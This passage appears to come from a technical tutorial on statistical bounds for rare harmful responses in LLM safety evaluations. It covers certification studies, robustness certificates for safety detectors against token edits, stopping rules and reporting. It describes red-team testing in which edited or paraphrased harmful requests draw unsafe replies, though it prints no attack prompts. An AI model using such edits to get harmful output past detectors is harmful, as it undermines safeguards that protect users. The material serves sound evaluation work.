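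A high lower bound on the failure rate takes few samples to establish, but showing that failures are rare takes far more. If 36 out of 36 draws fail, the 95% interval for the failure rate already starts above 90%.

In *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) certified six models on conversations related to 68 harmful goals. For each model and goal, they sampled 50 conversations from each of four distributions, and GPT-4o judged the replies. In one distribution, the next question depends on whether the model refused the last one, but the confidence interval stays valid because each whole conversation is an independent draw.

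For cybercrime, the median interval for DeepSeek-R1 under its worst distribution was 72% to 94%. For chemical and biological harm, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 0.1% to 10.6%, from one harmful conversation in 50. Even with none in 50, the upper end would have been 7.1%, so the design can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. Wang and colleagues bound how often GPT-4o judges a conversation harmful, so its errors carry over into the bounds.

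### A lower bound with no confidence level

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the chance of a harmful response to one fixed prompt. Its algorithm explores the tree of possible responses token by token, favoring branches that look likely to become harmful based on the model's internal activity. Whenever the judge marks a partial response as harmful, the algorithm adds the exact probability of that partial response to a running total. The branches it counts don't overlap, so the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm. If two harmful partial responses have probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.00003, the probability of harm is certainly at least 0.00013.

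This requires access to the model's internal state and token probabilities. It also requires a judge that, once it has labeled a partial response harmful, still labels it harmful however the response continues. A poor guess about which branches to explore weakens the bound but can't make it false.

In tests on small open models with 1,000 generated tokens each, the lower bounds ranged from zero to about one in a million. Clopper–Pearson intervals with the same number of tokens ran from zero to between 4% and 28%. This comparison slightly favors the new method, because 1,000 tokens produced only about 11 to 95 complete responses. The true probability could lie anywhere in the wide gap between the new lower bound and the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, so the new bound proves that harm is possible but not that it is rare. In several tests the judge was a list of three terms, so those bounds apply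 only to responses containing one of them.

The bound accounts for randomness in the response but not in the choice of edit. An evaluator could compute it for many randomly drawn edits and average the results. That average would estimate a lower limit on the overall failure rate, with ordinary sampling error from the choice of edits.

### How many responses pass before an unsafe one

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, ask how many times someone can send a prompt before an unsafe response appears. Let $T$ be the position of the first unsafe response. They want a bound $L$ for each prompt such that $T \ge L$ for 90% of prompts. If each response to a prompt is independently unsafe with probability $p$, then

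$$P(T \ge L) = (1-p)^{L-1},$$

so at $p = 0.001$ the largest $L$ that holds with 90% probability is 106.

Testing every new prompt until it fails would take too long, so they predict $L$ from the text of the prompt and then calibrate the predictions:

1. Collect responses to a set of training prompts and train a model to predict the quantiles of $T$.
2. For each prompt in a separate calibration set, fix a maximum number of responses and a probability of testing the prompt at all. Both can depend on the prompt but not on the responses.
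3. Weight each tested prompt by the inverse of its probability of being tested, and estimate how often an unsafe response arrives before the predicted bound.
4. Use the highest predicted quantile for which this estimate stays at or below 10%.

An experiment tested the method on 99,442 sentence openings that Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had to complete. A toxicity classifier scored about 30 million responses. Coverage stayed close to 90% at every budget tested. Without calibration, the bounds were too cautious. A simpler way of dividing the budget gave invalid bounds when the budget was small.

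The formally guaranteed coverage is below 90% by an amount that depends on the largest weight. With about 20,000 calibration prompts and 95% confidence, the guaranteed coverage is 87% if every weight is 1 but only 72% if weights can reach 10. The guarantee doesn't require successive responses to be independent, so it also covers a user whose later attempts build on earlier replies.

The 90% coverage is an average over prompts, which is a weakness when estimating tail risk. If dangerous prompts make up a tenth of the total, the bound could fail for all of them and still reach 90% coverage. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming 90% coverage for prompts selected because their bounds are especially high or low. They also list classifier labeling errors and changes in the prompt distribution as limitations.

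### A guarantee for every edit of one input

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a safety detector, a language model instructed to label requests as safe or unsafe. The method hides each token of a harmful request with probability $\beta$, uses another model to repair the text, and asks the detector to label the result. Let $g$ be the share of these altered versions that the detector flags as unsafe.

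Now take a second request that differs from the first in $d$ tokens. With probability $\beta^d$ the noise hides all $d$ of them, and the altered versions are then indistinguishable. The share flagged for the second request is therefore at least

$$g - (1 - \beta^d).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$ and $g = 0.995$, the bound is 0.095 for one changed token, 0.005 for two, and negative for three. The certificate therefore covers every replacement of up to two tokens. For a 15-token request and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is more than 260 billion edits.

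The true value of $g$ is unknown, so Chen and colleagues compute a 99% lower confidence bound on it from a million altered versions of each of 50 prompts. Each guarantee covers all the edits in its set but has up to a 1% chance of being wrong. The full set of tests, with several detectors and kinds of noise, took about two weeks on eight H800 GPUs. With GPT-4o as the detector, the guarantees covered 2.0 changed tokens on average.

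Much of that computation was probably unnecessary. The researchers recalculated the certificates for six of the configurations as if they had used fewer samples. With hidden tokens, the average certificate was 1.64 tokens at both a million and 100,000 samples, and 1.39 at 10,000.

The certificates are also narrow. They guarantee that the detector will keep flagging a request, not that the model will reply safely, and an ordinary paraphrase changes far more than two tokens. They depend on a very low threshold, at which the system flags a request if about one altered version in 22,000 looks unsafe. Such a system might flag many harmless requests, and the test on benign prompts was too small to show whether it does. At a threshold of 0.1, the average certificate falls to zero tokens. Larger certificates wouldn't always be desirable either, because by the researchers' count, changing about three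 well-chosen tokens removes the harmful meaning of a typical request.

### Stopping early

The usual confidence bounds assume that the evaluator chose the sample size in advance. Suppose an evaluator can take up to 10,000 draws and stops as soon as the 95% upper bound falls below 0.1%. That can happen at about 3,000 draws with no failures, 4,740 with one, 6,290 with two, 7,750 with three or 9,150 with four. A model whose true rate is 0.1% therefore has five chances to pass, and it passes about 12% of the time instead of 5%.

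An evaluator who plans to look at the results five times can use an error chance of 1% at each look. Another option is a confidence sequence, which is valid at all sample sizes at once. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses one to decide when to stop drawing responses from Llama-3.3-70B. Sampling stops when the confidence sequence shows, at 95% confidence, whether the error rate is acceptable, or when the budget runs out.

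A simple version compares two failure rates, the limit $p_0$ and a lower rate $p_1$ that the evaluator hopes is true. After $n$ draws with $k$ failures, the ratio

$$M_n = \left(\frac{p_1}{p_0}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^{n-k}$$

measures how much better $p_1$ fits the data. If the true rate is $p_0$ or higher, $M_n$ has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can check it after every draw. With $p_0 = 0.1\%$ and $p_1 = 0.01\%$, the model passes after 3,327 draws without a failure, and each failure adds about 2,560 draws. The freedom to stop at any time therefore adds only about 11% to the minimum of 2,995.

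Rules that stop sampling once an interval is narrow enough need particular care when failures are rare. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) recommends such a rule for evaluating coding tools, with a total width of 0.10 as an example target. With its interval for pass-or-fail results, sampling could stop after 35 responses without a failure, when the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. A tail evaluation should set its target width relative to the failure rate that matters. Ortin notes that evaluators should assess the stopping rule and the interval's coverage together.

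### Many metrics, and tuning on the test edits

If an evaluator computes 20 independent bounds at 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 64%. Wang and colleagues' study contains 1,632 intervals, so up to about 82 would be wrong on average even if everything worked as intended. The standard correction divides the permitted error by the number of bounds. For 20 bounds, this raises the upper limit after $n$ draws without a failure only from $3/n$ to $6/n$.

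*Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) applies this correction to two kinds of error made by rules for when a model should decline to answer. It chooses thresholds on one set of questions, freezes them, and computes the bounds on another set. With small sets, a difference of two errors can change whether a rule passes. For one model, a rule with 6 errors in 22 had an upper bound of 47% and met the limit of 50%, while a rule with 8 errors had a bound of 56% and failed.

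The final figures should come from edits that played no part in training the model or in any choice about how to make the estimate. If a developer finds 20 failing edits among 10,000, trains the model on those 20 and retests it on the same 10,000, they will probably see no failures, even though the training may have fixed only those 20 wordings. Choosing the threshold, the tail fraction or the proposal after seeing the results has a similar effect.

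### Comparing two models on the same edits

When an evaluator sends the same edits to two models, the edits that are hard for both cancel out of the comparison. Suppose an old model fails on 50 of 1,000 edits and a new one fails on 35, including 30 that the old model also fails on. Their failure rates differ by 1.5 percentage points. Treating the samples as independent gives a standard error of 0.9 points, which would make the comparison inconclusive.

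The two models' results differed on only 25 edits. The old model failed on 20 of these and the new one on the other 5. If the models were equally good, each of these failures would be equally likely to come from either model, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of 0.4%. The paired standard error of the difference in failure rates is 0.5 percentage points.

Ortin's advice to resample complete pairs works well for tail means. The evaluator draws edits with replacement, keeps both models' scores for each, recomputes both tail means and records the difference. Pairing helps less if the models do badly on different edits, as the models in Cao and colleagues' study usually did.

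Shared inputs also limit what the comparison shows. Ortin's example compares two models on the same 164 programming problems and gives a difference of 11.0 points, with an interval from 10.3 to 11.6. He treats complete runs as independent, so the interval reflects only the variation between reruns of those 164 problems, and an interval for new problems would be much wider.

### What to report

Ortin's checklist for reports includes the exact model version, settings, prompts, dates, number of runs, stopping rule and tokens used. A report on a tail evaluation also needs to include the edit distribution, the judge's errors and the results of the hand audit. The invented example below concerns one harmful request and a budget of 10,000 responses.

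| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Edits | 70% typos and 30% paraphrases from a named generator, with all texts published |
| Main quantity | Chance that a random edit gets a harmful response, fixed in advance |
| Model | Exact version, system prompt, temperature 1, length limit and test dates |
| Pilot | 1,000 responses, used only to choose settings |
| Main sample | 7,000 new edits with one response each and no early stopping |
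| Follow-up | 100 new responses to each of the 20 worst-looking edits |
| Judge | Flags scores of 0.9 or more, and caught 47 of 50 planted harmful replies |
| Flagged responses | 21, of which 12 were harmful, 8 were false alarms and 1 came from an edit that changed the request |
| Unflagged responses | None harmful among 1,000 chosen at random and read by hand |
| Repetition | 7 confirmed failures in one half of the main sample and 5 in the other |

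The estimated failure rate is 12/7,000, or 0.17%, with a 95% interval from 0.09% to 0.30%. Without the audit it would have been 0.30%.

That interval does not include failures that the judge missed. If we allow a 2.5% chance of error for each part, the rate of flagged failures is at most 0.30% and the rate of missed ones is at most 0.37%, so the total is at most 0.67% with 95% confidence. Missed failures account for more than half of this bound, so reading more unflagged responses would tighten it with less effort than a larger sample would.

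If the worst 5% of responses have the same scores as in the earlier example, the tail mean is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.013, and the previous formula gives a bound of 0.65. Both numbers rely on the judge's scores, because the audit only checked whether responses were harmful.

In the follow-up, one paraphrase drew 38 harmful responses out of 100. Even after correcting for picking it as the worst of 20 paraphrases, its failure rate is at least 24%. A developer should fix how the model responds to that wording, whatever the average failure rate is.

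For 10,000 uses, these figures imply about 17 harmful responses on average, with an upper bound of 67, if users' wordings resemble the tested ones. The report should state that condition next to these numbers.
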